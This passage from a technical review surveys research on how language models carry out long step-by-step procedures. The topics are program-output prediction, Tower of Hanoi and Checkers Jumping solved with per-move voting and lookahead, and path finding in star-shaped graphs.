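The commands are hard to copy because they look alike. Five variables have only 120 possible orders, so a program with 128 such lines must repeat some of them. If the lines are random, about 65% of them have a duplicate elsewhere in a 128-line program, compared with 6% in an 8-line program. A model that finds its place by matching the last line it wrote can continue from the wrong copy. Duplicates can't be the only cause of copying errors, since in Rahmani's illustration the model writes a line that doesn't appear in the program. Line numbers could help the model keep its place, but Rahmani didn't test them.

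The pattern is reversed on ordinary code. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a debugger, a tool that runs a program one line at a time or jumps ahead to a chosen line. The models reliably predicted which line would run next, and most of their errors were in the values of variables. Ordinary functions are short and their lines differ, so a model can keep its place in them more easily.

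The debugger commands can also be used to test step size directly. Single-line steps were easier than jumps, and accuracy fell as a jump skipped more states. Even so, a fine-tuned version of Meta's model got 77.9% of CruxEval outputs right when it jumped straight to the return value, and 83.2% when the prompt also named the line that returns it. The original model scored 85.0% in Rahmani's test when it traced every line. The two models had different training, but skipping the trace seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on functions this short. A model with 1.8 billion parameters scored only 48.0% when it jumped straight to the return value, and 57.7% when the prompt also named the line.

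### Strings and the cost of writing every state

Strings made up 46% of the outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong answers from Meta's model. To find out why, Rahmani nested simple functions inside each other, so that each one worked on the result of the last. With numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, the model got every program right at a depth of five, with ten programs of each kind. For strings, Rahmani used only functions that the model got right at least 90% of the time on their own, and 95.3% on average. The last column shows the accuracy to expect if errors were independent:

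| Nested string functions | Measured accuracy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

Rahmani blames the tokenizer. The separator "-." is one token on its own, but that token doesn't occur in the tokenized form of "a-.-.b", so a model told to split the string there can't find it by matching tokens. The string steps are also larger than the number steps, which further weakens the comparison. The number functions do things like doubling a value, while one string function changes the case of every letter in a single line of code. Others repeat the string or insert separators, so the next function has more text to process.

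Rahmani also rewrote the programs the model had failed on so that they wrote out intermediate values, and sometimes turned a string operation into a loop over single characters. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.4% on CruxEval, but by only three to five points on the nested string functions. The scores couldn't fall, because he rewrote only those programs.

Smaller steps also make the trace longer. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model ran out of room on 0.8% of CruxEval problems and 4.1% of those in HumanEval, another set of short programs. On HumanEval, this caused almost half of its failures. A typical cause is a nested loop that, for each character of a string, goes through that character and all later ones. For a string of 40 characters, the body of the inner loop runs 820 times. At two lines per run and 20 tokens per line, the trace takes about 33,000 tokens.

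### Learning from occasional printouts

A trace that gives the state less often is shorter, but the model has to keep track of the state across several commands. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, studied how this affects learning. Their training texts are transcripts of Python sessions that reorder five variables and print some of them at intervals. The model gets feedback on its tracking only at the printouts.

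They fine-tuned a small pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on sessions of 64 commands. Its accuracy dropped quickly as the gap between printouts grew from one command to four. When each command reordered all five variables instead of swapping two, the model failed as soon as any command went without a printout. Transformers trained from scratch didn't learn the task either. The problem is probably training more than capacity, as it was for the transformers that He and colleagues trained on rearrangements.

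A recurrent model of the same size, DeltaNet, did learn the task. It trained on sessions of up to 64 commands with at most eight between printouts, and it still worked with 128 commands and 16 between printouts. Only a version that can flip the sign of part of its memory succeeded, and such a flip is a natural way to represent a swap. When the team restricted the one attention head that flipped the sign, tracking broke down.

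Siems and colleagues give three reasons why real code is harder:

- *Unseen branches.* A program may branch on a random number or on the reply from another computer, which the model can't see.
- *Approximated operations.* A model may skip an expensive loop and guess its result.
- *Working backwards.* If the task is to find an input that gives a certain output, several inputs may fit.

In all three cases the model no longer knows the state and has to keep track of several possibilities and their probabilities. For example, if a program swaps two variables with probability one half, both orders are equally likely until a printout rules one out. Smaller steps help with a skipped loop but not with an unseen branch, where the information is missing. If the model guesses the loop's result instead, it writes a single value into the trace and treats it as certain in later steps.

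The team also showed that a recurrent model like DeltaNet can lose track of these probabilities. Each printout that rules out half of the possibilities should double the probability of the rest. DeltaNet can't do this rescaling because its memory changes only by linear updates, so the stored numbers halve each time. After about 130 such printouts, they are too small for the bfloat16 format to represent. The argument uses specially constructed sequences, and the team hasn't tested it on real programs.

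### Errors inside an operation and errors in what to run

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025), four reasoning models predicted the results of 427 Python programs, each with 12 inputs. The models were DeepSeek R1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an OpenAI model that the paper calls both o4-mini and GPT-4o. They were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of input. For each wrong answer on a valid input, the researchers read the reasoning and assigned the failure to one of nine categories. Added up over the four models and grouped by the part of the step that failed, the counts are:

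| What went wrong | Categories | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of an operation | Computation (670), built-in functions (55) | 725 | 52% |
| The choice of what to run | Skipped statements (113), control flow (89) | 202 | 14% |
| Which item to use | Indexing | 127 | 9% |
| Copying the input or the answer | Misreported output (116), misread input (97) | 213 | 15% |
| Other | Unchecked logic (99), invented results (34) | 133 | 10% |

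The boundaries between these types of error are not sharp. One of the indexing errors involved a loop from −11 down to 0 in steps of −1. The loop never runs, because −11 is already below 0, but Claude ran it anyway, which could equally count as an error in what to run.

Many computation errors were small, such as evaluating 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 or counting 96 items in a list of 100. Others came from lines that look simple but require a lot of computation, such as converting a very large number to binary. The programs the models got wrong had fewer branches on average than the ones they got right, which also suggests that control flow was not the main difficulty.

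The researchers took a sample of 439 failures, calculated the correct value for each miscomputed operation, and gave it to the model together with the correct part of its reasoning. This fixed 58% of the answers. In the rest, the model did not use the value, had already made other mistakes, or made new ones. The researchers found the faulty operations by hand, so a model that had to decide for itself when to use a calculator might gain less.

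Skipped steps are more of a problem in longer procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models lists of simple calculations such as "S5 = S4 / S2". The lists had no branches and each value had its own name, so it was always clear which step came next and which values to use. Average accuracy still fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95 steps. Some responses carried out fewer steps than listed or gave an answer too early. Accuracy was also about 24 percentage points lower when a calculation could use values from up to seven steps back than when it used only the most recent ones.

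### Frontier models without an interpreter

Training on execution can make models much better at predicting what programs output. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) rewarded Meta's model for correct predictions. A version that also trained on solving programming-contest problems predicted the output of its own solutions with 80.2% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for the original model. A version trained only on predicting outputs reached 85.0%. For smaller models, they also used traces in plain English, which can summarize a long loop in a sentence. The main remaining weakness was operations such as logarithms and the multiplication of large numbers, each of which takes a single line of code.

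The most demanding recent test is *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026). It has 400 cases, mostly from programming contests, and the models couldn't run any code. For each program, they had to predict the output for an input that leads to a short run and for one that leads to a longer run. They also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop of the longer run, and again right after the loop. The table shows the share of correct answers, counting missing ones as wrong:

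| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |

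Longer runs also tend to involve larger numbers and different branches, so length alone doesn't explain the gap between the first two columns. The state questions are also harder because they require several values at once. But a model that traced the whole run correctly would pass through these states on its way to the output, so the lower scores on state questions suggest that some correct outputs came from a shortcut.

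One program shows how such a shortcut can work. It reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counters for each character. On the long input, which repeats "01" 501 times, the loop runs 1,002 times, and a full trace would have about 6,000 entries. After m repetitions of "01", the output is m × (m + 1), so the long input gives 501 × 502 = 251,502. A model that spots the pattern in the first few rounds needs only one multiplication. Chen and colleagues can't tell from the answers which method a model used.

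Shortcuts of this kind are rarer in ordinary software. Thirty of the cases run the same routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, on different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of the 120 questions about this routine right, and every other model and setting got none. Chen and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra.

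## Executing Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping move by move

In Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, the answer is the complete list of moves, so a model can't skip steps as it sometimes can when predicting a program's output. Both puzzles have a known procedure that can be explained in a prompt, so they test whether a model can carry out the same small operation hundreds or thousands of times.

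*Tower of Hanoi* has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one top disk at a time, never onto a smaller disk, until the whole stack is on the third peg. A simple procedure does this in 2^n − 1 moves. Every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk.

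*Checkers Jumping* uses a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. Red moves only right and blue only left. A checker can slide into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other color to reach it. The two colors have to change places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With two checkers of each color, the board goes through these positions:

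```
RR_BB  R_RBB  RBR_B  RBRB_  RB_BR  _BRBR  B_RBR  BBR_R  BB_RR
```

If every move has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the product rule gives the error rate that allows an even chance of a flawless run:

| Puzzle | Moves | Error rate per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | 2.2% |
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 0.27% |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | 0.07% (7 in 10,000) |
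| Hanoi, 20 disks | 1,048,575 | 0.00007% (7 in 10 million) |
| Checkers, 11 of each color | 143 | 0.48% |
| Checkers, 15 of each color | 255 | 0.27% |

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The puzzles became a subject of public argument in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and two other puzzles to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which had to write out the whole solution. On Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight and got nothing right with a few more. On Checkers Jumping, they already failed with four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

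Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed how the team had tested the models. A move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for 13 disks needs more than 80,000, but the test allowed only 64,000. Some models stopped early and wrote that the list would get too long, and the team scored this as failure. Some cases of a third puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. In a small trial, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks rather than a list of moves, and they almost always wrote a correct one. The Decoder, a news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained many mistakes.

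Output limits don't explain the main result. Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well short of any limit. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable cases and the towers of more than 12 disks. They found that with ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves, and with eight, it came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes Tower of Hanoi runs in which no response reached the 30,000-token limit.

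In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed at Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs of travelers once the team used only solvable cases.

The models most likely knew the procedure but made mistakes while carrying it out. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula for accumulating noise also fits Tower of Hanoi. A constant error rate doesn't fit, because if half of the ten-disk runs go wrong by move 100, the rate is about 0.7% per move. At that rate only 81% of five-disk runs would be flawless, but the model was nearly perfect on five disks.

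### One call per move

Five months after the Apple paper, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 moves right. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no hidden reasoning before it answers.

They gave every move its own model call, an approach called *atomic decomposition*. The prompt contains the rules, the procedure, the current position and the last move, which the model needs because the procedure alternates. The model replies with the next move and the new position, and a program passes both to the next call. No call sees any moves before that, so the text doesn't grow and a history of mistakes can't make new ones more likely. In the running totals that Sinha and colleagues studied, earlier mistakes did have that effect. Gemini had also restarted from the current position,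 but it had to produce several moves per call. Its prompts also followed the original ones, which don't include the procedure in their standard form.

Each call takes many forward passes. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 538 tokens per move in preliminary tests, and the shortest reply in the first round of the full run had 256. A typical reply names the top disk on each peg, checks which moves are legal, and then writes out the new position. So the model divides even an "atomic" step of the puzzle into smaller steps.

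On a sample of moves, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 0.22% of the time, and this rate didn't rise with the number of disks. But at that rate the model would still make about 2,300 wrong moves in a solution of about a million. Meyerson and colleagues therefore made several calls for each move and accepted an answer only once it had k more votes than any other.

Suppose a call is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then wins with probability

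1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The odds of the wrong answer winning are the odds of a single wrong vote, raised to the power k. For GPT-4.1 mini, those odds are about 1 to 450 on one vote, and with a lead of three they shrink to about 1 in 93 million:

| Lead required | Chance that a move goes wrong | Wrong moves expected in the whole run | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22% | 2,300 | practically zero |
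| 2 | 5 in a million | 5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 0.01 | 98.9% |

Each additional vote in the lead makes a wrong result about 450 times rarer. A tower of 30 disks takes a thousand times as many moves, but a lead of four votes would still give a 97.5% chance of success if the error rate stayed the same.

When nearly all votes agree, a lead of three takes only slightly more than three calls per move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projects a cost of $3,500 for the full run with GPT-4.1 mini. The reasoning model o3-mini had almost the same error rate, 0.18%, but would have cost $9,400. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18% of moves wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 12 and cost $71,200. The cheapest candidate was the open model gpt-oss-20B, at $1,700 with an error rate of 3.6% and a lead of six. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini because its service was more reliable.

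### Discarding suspicious replies

The formula assumes that wrong votes on the same move are independent. To bring the votes closer to independence, Meyerson and colleagues discarded some replies before counting. They threw out any reply longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate jumped to around 10% beyond about 700 tokens. They also threw out replies in the wrong format, including any in which the new position didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Discarding these replies barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. That number had been far higher than independent errors would produce.

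Move 10,241 still needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg held 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. The correct move takes disk 2 from that peg to another. The paper prints two wrong replies in which the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. One reply then wrote 13 at the start of the list and the other wrote it at the end, so the wrong votes were split between two answers, which helped the correct one win.

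By the same analysis, making one move per call costs the least. If a call makes m moves, its vote is useful only if nearly all of them are right, so the cost grows in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, ten moves per call would cost only about 2% more than one, but a thousand would cost about nine times as much as one. These estimates assume that a move is equally hard whether the model makes it alone or in a series.

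In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues let GPT-4.1 mini decide how to split up multiplication problems, with votes on each split and each partial result. With enough votes, it solved all the problems multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% of those multiplying two six-digit numbers.

*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article by Cognizant, where most of the team works, attributes reliability to how the work is organized rather than to larger models. That holds only if the right answer is the most common one at every step, and in Checkers Jumping the most common answer is sometimes wrong.

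### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied atomic decomposition, with one call per move, to both puzzles, again with the strategy in the prompt and without tools. For most models, this worked better than writing the whole solution at once, and better than letting the model stop after any number of moves and then restarting from the position it had reached. But for GPT-5.2, restarting worked better on larger puzzles.

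On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. At that rate, a vote that stops once one answer leads by three picks the wrong answer about once in 1,500 moves. On Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. These hard moves appeared for o4-mini from 12 checkers of each color and for GPT-5.2 at 15.

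Voting makes an error on such a step more likely. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right one 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it only 1.7% of the time. The chain will then almost never get past this move, even if the rest of it is almost perfect.

Which steps are hard also depends on the model, not only on the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé compared how each model's errors were distributed over the moves of a 13-checker puzzle, and the distributions differed far more between two models than between two samples from the same model. They suggest combining the answers of several models, but didn't test it.

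Most of the errors came from applying moves, not choosing them. When o4-mini was given each move and only had to apply it, with 32 votes per move, it did hardly better than when it also had to choose the move. It usually chose the right checker to move and then wrote the new board incorrectly. On its hardest steps, a red checker joins a long block of reds, and o4-mini leaves out one of the reds, making the board too short. GPT-5.2 tends to add an extra blue checker to a long block of blues.

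The errors in Checkers Jumping are the copying errors seen in the tests with repetitive strings. Tower of Hanoi avoids them because every disk has its own number, which works like a signpost token. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the cells but leave this to future work. If numbering works, it would make a hard step easy without changing the number of moves per call.

It might also help to have a program count each board's cells before the vote and reject boards with a checker missing or added, much as Meyerson and colleagues' program rejected positions with missing disks. The right answer could then win even if the model gives it only a third of the time. Pushkin and Abbé's voting test had no such filter, and they doubt that discarding suspicious replies would catch errors that the model makes consistently. A count would catch boards of the wrong length even if the model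 makes them consistently, but it would miss a board with the right number of checkers in the wrong places.

### Looking eight moves ahead

Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy is to make the steps slightly larger when the model seems unsure:

1. The model predicts the next move and board several times, each in a separate call that sees only the current board. The number of calls equals the number of checkers of each color.
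2. If all the predictions agree, the program accepts them.
3. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, with the board after each. Some of these *rollouts* start from the current board and others from the board one move earlier.
4. A rollout that starts one move earlier must first reproduce the move already made. If it doesn't, the program discards it and asks for another.
5. Each rollout then casts one vote for the move in question, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

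The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle. GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, and Qwen is the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with reasoning on.

| Model | Checkers of each color | One call per move | One call per move, with voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
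| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved nearly every puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers but few or none with 13, 15 or 17. If errors only accumulated with length, 16 would be harder than 15. The pattern is consistent with some steps being hard because of the particular board. Qwen did better with plain voting than with lookahead at 14 checkers, so lookahead isn't always better.

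GPT-5.2's hardest move in the 15-checker puzzle shows why the earlier start matters. Rollouts that began at that move got it right 50% of the time, compared with 74% for those that began one move earlier and 100% for those that began two moves earlier. The rollouts from one move earlier were right about 74% of the time at each of their eight positions, which fits Pushkin and Abbé's finding that a GPT-5.2 rollout with a correct first move almost always stays correct. The filter in the fourth step removes rollouts that start badly, so nearly all the remaining ones should get the hard move right. Each round of voting adds one vote from each starting point, so if the vote from the earlier start is always right, the wrong answer can tie but never lead.

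A call given only the current board can't benefit from a correct history. Every attempt has the same input, so if the model usually answers that input wrong, asking again doesn't help. Starting one move earlier gives the model a different route to the same board. Splitting the task into single moves can therefore work worse than splitting it into slightly longer steps.

But the steps can't get much larger. o4-mini's accuracy fell over the eight moves of a rollout, and lookahead made some easy moves slightly less reliable. So the program uses rollouts only when the single-move predictions disagree.

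Pushkin and Abbé also removed parts of the method one at a time. With 13 checkers, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% when the rollouts stopped at the move in question, and to 0% when they all started from the current board. For GPT-5.2 with 15 checkers, the same changes lowered it from 100% to 32% and 60%, respectively. The moves before and after a hard step both help, and their relative importance depends on the model.

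With o4-mini, solving Checkers Jumping with 13 checkers took about 460,000 tokens with one call per move, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with lookahead. These totals may include the prompts. Even one call per move used about 2,400 tokens for each of the 195 moves.

The method also fails if all the first predictions agree on a wrong answer, because the program then accepts it without any rollouts. If a wrong answer comes up 90% of the time, 17 predictions all agree on it in 17% of cases, while 70 all agree in only 0.06%. Pushkin and Abbé therefore used 70 for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers and for Qwen with 16. Each GPT-5.2 solution to the 323-move puzzle took about 43 million tokens.

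## Choosing the next step on the way to a goal

In Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, the prompt gave the strategy, so a model only had to carry out the moves. In a maze or a proof, the model also has to choose each step. A wrong choice may become apparent only many steps later, so the forward pass that makes the choice may need information about steps far ahead.

Carrying out steps in a given order is easier to learn than choosing the next step. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a one-layer transformer with ordinary training learns to apply a listed sequence of operations one at a time in its chain of thought.

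### A star with five arms

Take a network of 21 numbered points, or *nodes*. Five arms leave the start node, 17, and each arm has four links, or *edges*:

```
17 → 42 →  8 → 63 → 25
17 → 90 → 31 →  5 → 74
17 → 12 → 56 → 88 → 39
17 →  3 → 71 → 20 → 66
17 → 49 → 94 → 15 → 37
```

The prompt lists the 20 edges, such as "56 88" and "17 3", in random order, without showing the arms. It then gives the start, 17, and the goal, 39. The model has to write the path 12, 56, 88, 39.

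The last three nodes are easy. After 12, for example, the model finds the only edge that begins with 12 and copies its other end. But five edges begin with 17, and nothing about 12 itself marks it as the right choice. To write the first node in one forward pass, the model has to follow every arm for four edges, trace the path back from 39 through 88 and 56, or guess with a one-in-five chance of being right.

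Starting from the goal, there is nothing to choose, because every node except 17 has exactly one edge leading into it. The model can write 88, 56, 12, 17, each with a single lookup, and then copy the path in the opposite order: 12, 56, 88, 39. It writes eight nodes instead of four. It could also walk down one arm after another until it reaches 39:

| Method | Nodes written | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|
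| Path from the start | 4 | The first node, which takes at least three dependent lookups or a guess |
| One arm after another | 4 to 20, on average 12 | Picking an arm it hasn't tried yet |
| Path from the goal, then reversed | 8 | Turning round at the start node |

Working backward takes so little computation only because the arms never join. If several edges led into each node, the model would have to choose between edges when working backward too.

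### Star graphs in 2024

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained three models on such stars. A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model started from scratch, while GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, had already trained on ordinary text. Each model saw 200,000 stars of one shape and then had to solve new stars of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large got the whole path right when it wrote from the start, and when it wrote from the goal back to the start:

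| Star | Guessing the arm | From the start | From the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 edges | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 19 edges | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 4 edges | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 4 edges | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 4 edges | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% |

The two smaller models also did no better than guessing when working from the start, but got at least 96% right when working from the goal. The exception was with twenty arms, where they learned neither direction.

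Too little depth can't explain the failure, because Tian and colleagues proved that three attention layers are enough to follow three links, and GPT-2 Large has 36. Errors didn't accumulate along the path either. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small transformer the correct first node, it completed even the longest arms they tested almost without mistakes.

They attribute this to how language models are trained. During training, the model predicts each token of the correct answer after seeing all the correct tokens before it. It soon learns to continue an arm by looking up the next edge, and from then on, predicting the later nodes doesn't help it learn which arm to choose. It can learn that only from predicting the first node, where a partly correct method doesn't help. A model that traces two of the three links back from the goal guesses no better than one that traces none. Even when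 GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, it got 18.9% right on the star with five arms.

Changing the training signal helped in some cases. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to work out every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then solved 99.0% of the stars with five arms and 97.8% of those with ten. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests it had found the backward route. But it solved none of the stars with twenty arms or with arms of 19 edges, and the models trained from scratch failed on nearly everything.

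The format of the prompt also affects whether a model learns the task. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained six-layer transformers on star-shaped graphs with two to five arms, each four edges long, with 11 training runs per setting. No run learned to write the path from the start when the edges were in random order. Every run did when each arm's edges were together and in order and the question came before the graph. When the question came after the graph instead, only one run in 11 learned the star with five arms.

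When the question comes last, the model can't use it while reading the graph. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because putting the question first made no difference when the edges were in random order. A model that could attend in both directions while reading the graph also failed in that setting.

### Backward, then forward, in one chain

A single chain of thought can contain both the backward path and its reversal. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to write such a chain. Their graphs are trees, in which every node has one parent but may have several children. The model receives the edges in random order, the root at the top of the tree, and a goal node at the end of a branch:

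1. The model finds the edge that leads into the current node and writes it down, which gives it the parent.
2. It repeats this until it reaches the root.
3. It then follows the edges it has written in the other direction, down to the goal.

On the way down the tree, the model may reach a parent with several children, but only one of them is on the written path. It therefore has to write the backward path before it can find the forward path with single lookups.

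One attention head is enough to climb the tree to the root. Going up and back down takes two heads, one to find the next node and one to track the direction and switch it at the root. Yang and colleagues proved that ordinary training teaches the heads these roles and that the trained model solves trees it has never seen.

Earlier experiments by Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues found that deeper transformers, trained to write only the path from the root, climb the tree internally, layer by layer. A model can therefore do the backward search in its layers or in its text. Doing it in text takes twice as many tokens but needs only one layer.

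### Steps that depend on the whole input

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much of the input a model has to combine to do better than guessing. A task's *globality degree* is the smallest number of input tokens that give useful information about the answer when the model also knows how often each token occurs in the input.

Their main example is a graph of 2n nodes that form either one ring or two separate rings of n nodes each. The model has to decide whether two given nodes are connected. In the single ring, the two nodes are n edges apart. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. The number of training steps transformers needed grew roughly exponentially with n, and a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once n reached 7.

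On random graphs, by contrast, a transformer soon got more than 80% of such questions right, probably because nodes with many edges are more likely to be connected. This shortcut doesn't work on rings, where every node has exactly two edges.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that standard transformers learn a task efficiently only if its globality degree stays constant as the input grows. For a variant of the ring task, they prove that a transformer of polynomial size can't learn to do even slightly better than guessing. This is a limit on training, because weights that solve the task exist if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

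A chain of thought avoids the limit if each of its steps depends on only a few tokens. For parity, the running result after each bit depends on two tokens. For the rings, the chain can start at one node and follow the edges until it reaches the other node or returns to its start. Each step has a globality degree of at most 3, and transformers learned this chain easily.

A chain of thought that writes out a path through a star graph from the start still has a global step, because choosing the first node requires combining several edges. Three edges connect node 12 to the goal, node 39, and knowing only two of them leaves a one-in-five chance of guessing the first node correctly. The later nodes are easy to find, but they come too late to help choose the first. The order of a chain's intermediate results can therefore matter as much as the results themselves.

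Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to models that can write a scratchpad but are trained only on the final answer. These models can't learn the variant of the ring task either.

### The inductive scratchpad

A chain with small, learnable steps can still fail on problems longer than those in training. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on 6-step walks in 24-node graphs and tested it on 12-step walks. Each step was the same kind of lookup, but the model had learned to write chains of the length it had seen, so it was perfect at 6 steps and failed at 12.

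Their *inductive scratchpad* separates the steps with a special token. While writing a new step, the model can attend only to the question and the previous step, and the positions are renumbered as if no earlier steps existed. Each step therefore has the same form, however long the chain is. With this change, the model also solved the walks of 12 steps. The same method extended parity from 30 bits in training to 50 or 55 in testing, and addition from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 digits to 26 with a less natural input format.

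This has much the same effect as atomic decomposition, but within a single response. It requires the latest step to contain the whole state. On a ring, the current node is enough, but in a search that can run into dead ends, the state must also include the nodes already visited.

### Lookahead

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) studies graphs in which paths branch and join. It measures the difficulty of a choice by its *lookahead*, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. The star with five arms has a lookahead of 4, but its lookahead would be 1 if all the wrong arms ended after one edge.

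A six-layer transformer was trained on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes to name the next node on a path to the goal. Because most random graphs had a lookahead of 1 or 2, a model trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of 5, which did occur in training. A model trained on graphs with every lookahead up to 20 in equal proportion was almost perfect. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

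To see how the model searched, the team changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. The model had learned the merging that Tian and colleagues analyzed. It kept a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph and extended all the sets in parallel.

Graph size was a bigger obstacle than lookahead. With 14 training runs per graph size, the share of eight-layer models that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the models larger didn't consistently help on graphs of up to 31 nodes.

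Writing out the search didn't solve this problem either. Saparov and colleagues had models write a *depth-first search*, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end and then returns to the last node with an untried branch. Models with three layers could learn it at every graph size in the experiment, but the models still struggled more as the graphs grew. Larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation in total. All the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers note that much larger models, looped transformers or training on gradually harder examples might change the result.

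Suppose such a search starts at node 1 and the goal is node 5, with edges from 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. If it tries 2 first, it writes 2, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5. When the search returns to node 1, the forward pass that picks the next node has to find an edge from 1 to a node that isn't in the chain yet. If there were none, it would have to find the node from which the search first reached 1.

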